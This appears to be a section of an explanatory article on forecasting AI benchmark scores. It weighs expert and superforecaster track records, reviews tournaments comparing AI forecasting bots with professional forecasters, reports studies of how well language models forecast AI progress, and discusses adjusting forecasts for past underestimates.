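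Forecasters often check how many outcomes fall within their intervals, but an interval from 0% to 100% contains every possible benchmark score and gives no information about which is likely. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), a study of airline demand, recommends considering this count together with the width of the intervals and a proper score.

### Experts and superforecasters

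A forecaster who starts from other people's forecasts can use Bayes' rule to weight each group, just as with trends. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results, on average, about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, and a forecaster who began with equal weights would now give the experts 98% of the weight. If all four came from one surprise about language models, only the average ratio counts, and the experts' weight is 72%.

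The lower figure is closer to what the evidence supports, and it applies only to AI benchmarks. Across all subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Members of the public who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these short-range questions and participants' beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. The result is therefore a reason to lean towards the experts on next year's benchmark scores, but it gives little guidance about long-range forecasts.

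When the groups disagree, averaging their medians can repeat the halfway error. A mixture of their distributions keeps both views. Metaculus combines numerical forecasts this way, according to its report on its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters.

The reasons behind a forecast also matter. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported when its panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, and the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group on this question. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It points out that many superforecasters expected an early win because of how the benchmark works.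 ForecastBench compares new AI systems with superforecasts from 2024, many of its questions depend on data that machines can look up quickly, and its organisers test several systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck.

The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. The superforecasters predicted when AI would reach a score, and the summary presented their early date as a forecast of an ability. Their 2028 date is therefore not a forecast of AI's judgement. Not all of them thought the benchmark was easy to beat, and one expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI".

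### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems caught up on ForecastBench sooner than those dates suggest. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, a first for any system. The institute warns that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

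Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in that comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. It also raises the possibility that models copy market prices. In an earlier test, one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Such a model can be accurate, but someone who already knows the market price learns almost nothing from it.

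Metaculus tournaments avoid the outdated comparison by giving both sides new questions. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the following tournament, again too small to distinguish from a tie. Good Judgment's remark that the professionals had led every tournament by a large margin was therefore out of date by the end of the year.

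In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions, by 3.47 points, but worse on the other types. Forecasts of benchmark scores are also numerical, but this result rests on only 21 questions, which is too few to be encouraging.

Adding more bots did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Combining forecasts cancels out errors that differ between forecasters, but weak bots add errors, and bots built on the same few models probably share many of them.

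de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes what the best systems do well. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had thought that language models could not compete. He now finds that an AI agent can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical rates. He also finds that agents sometimes misapply probability or are too sure of their reasoning.

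These tournaments cover elections, company results and many other events over a few months. Evidence about forecasts of AI progress is less favourable. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on CUSP, a collection of 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. All six models dated the advances too late on average. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4, the newest model.

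Some of that lateness arises because the collection contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. If a model predicts a sensible date for each of 100 possible advances, some will come earlier than predicted and others later, but the collection leaves out any that come after March 2026. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore look somewhat too pessimistic.

Wu and colleagues also asked about the future. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, they asked the models when it would reach 83%. A model reached 83.4% in May, and all six had predicted a later date. The rise is only 0.22 in log-odds, which takes about one month at a gain of 2.5 a year and under three months at 1.0. A forecaster using either trend would have given a date by July. (A question that resolves this quickly is also more likely to be an underestimate than one that is still open.)

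The models' longer forecasts have a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues asked for the best scores on several benchmarks in October 2026, April 2027 and October 2027. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, DeepSeek R1 predicted a best score of 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, which is impossible because a record can't fall. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, made the same mistake for the version of the test that allows tools. GPT-5.4's predictions rose from 56.8% in April 2026 to 74% in October 2027, but only by about 0.5 in log-odds a year, half the slow trend in the invented example. That forecast could still prove right, since this benchmark may be slower than most.

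More background information improved the forecasts only a little. A predicted date scores 0.90 if it is off by a month and 0.30 if it is off by a year. On advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.24 without search and 0.31 when it could search for anything published before that point. It scored 0.75 when search was unrestricted and it could find the answers.

Models are much better at estimating how existing AI systems perform. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that models correctly ordered 77% to 80% of pairs of systems by their performance on a benchmark, though they did less well with systems newer than their training data. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) hid some results from three cybersecurity benchmarks and had models estimate them from the rest. The two leading models' estimates correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98.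 But the models' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

A forecaster can therefore use AI to collect past scores, find comparable benchmarks and fill gaps in the starting data, but should still base the width of the forecast range on past errors. The six models in CUSP are older than the best systems in the Metaculus tournaments, and nobody has yet published a comparable test of how well the newest systems forecast AI benchmark scores.

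### Correcting for past underestimates

Most benchmark forecasts have been too low, so a forecaster might raise the next one by the average past error. Critics object that this replaces underestimates with overestimates. We can roughly test this against past forecasts.

Hypermind's two forecasts for 2022 were too low by an average of 1.2 in log-odds. If the AI Digest respondents had added that amount to their medians for the end of 2025, their Cybench forecast would have risen from 62% to 84%, close to the actual 82%. But their FrontierMath forecast would have risen from 40% to 69%, when the result was 40.7%, and their SWE-bench Verified forecast from 88% to 96%, when the result was 80.9%. Across the four benchmarks, the typical error would have grown from 0.65 to 1.1 in log-odds.

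The same correction would have helped the LEAP panel. Its median expert forecast was 14% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems for the end of 2026, and adding 1.2 in log-odds raises that to 35%. The best score was already at least 33% by the end of 2025. A panellist who had learned only from the AI Digest survey, where the average error was 0.27, would have raised the forecast to 18%. The right correction changed from one exercise to the next, and nobody could have known in advance which one to use.

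Forecasts of fast progress have also overshot, including the very fast 2025 that Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had thought plausible and the extrapolated time horizons that Naam criticises. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress was running at 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, which would move the scenario's takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Within months they raised the estimate to 75%, so anyone who had slowed their forecasts to match the first figure would soon have had to speed them up again.

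A correction also has to match the indicator. In the tournament that Open Philanthropy reviewed, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing hardware and the number of papers. Raising every forecast would have made about half of them worse.

The six one-year errors average about +0.6 in log-odds. They come from only two forecasting exercises, and if they carry about as much information as two independent errors, the uncertainty in that average is also about 0.6. This is too much uncertainty to justify adding the full 0.6 to every forecast. Adding half of that, 0.3, is reasonable for a new benchmark near its floor, where forecasters have made their largest underestimates. In the worked example, this would raise the median from 44% to about 51%. Near the top of the scale, the SWE-bench forecasts were too high, so past errors don't justify adding anything there.
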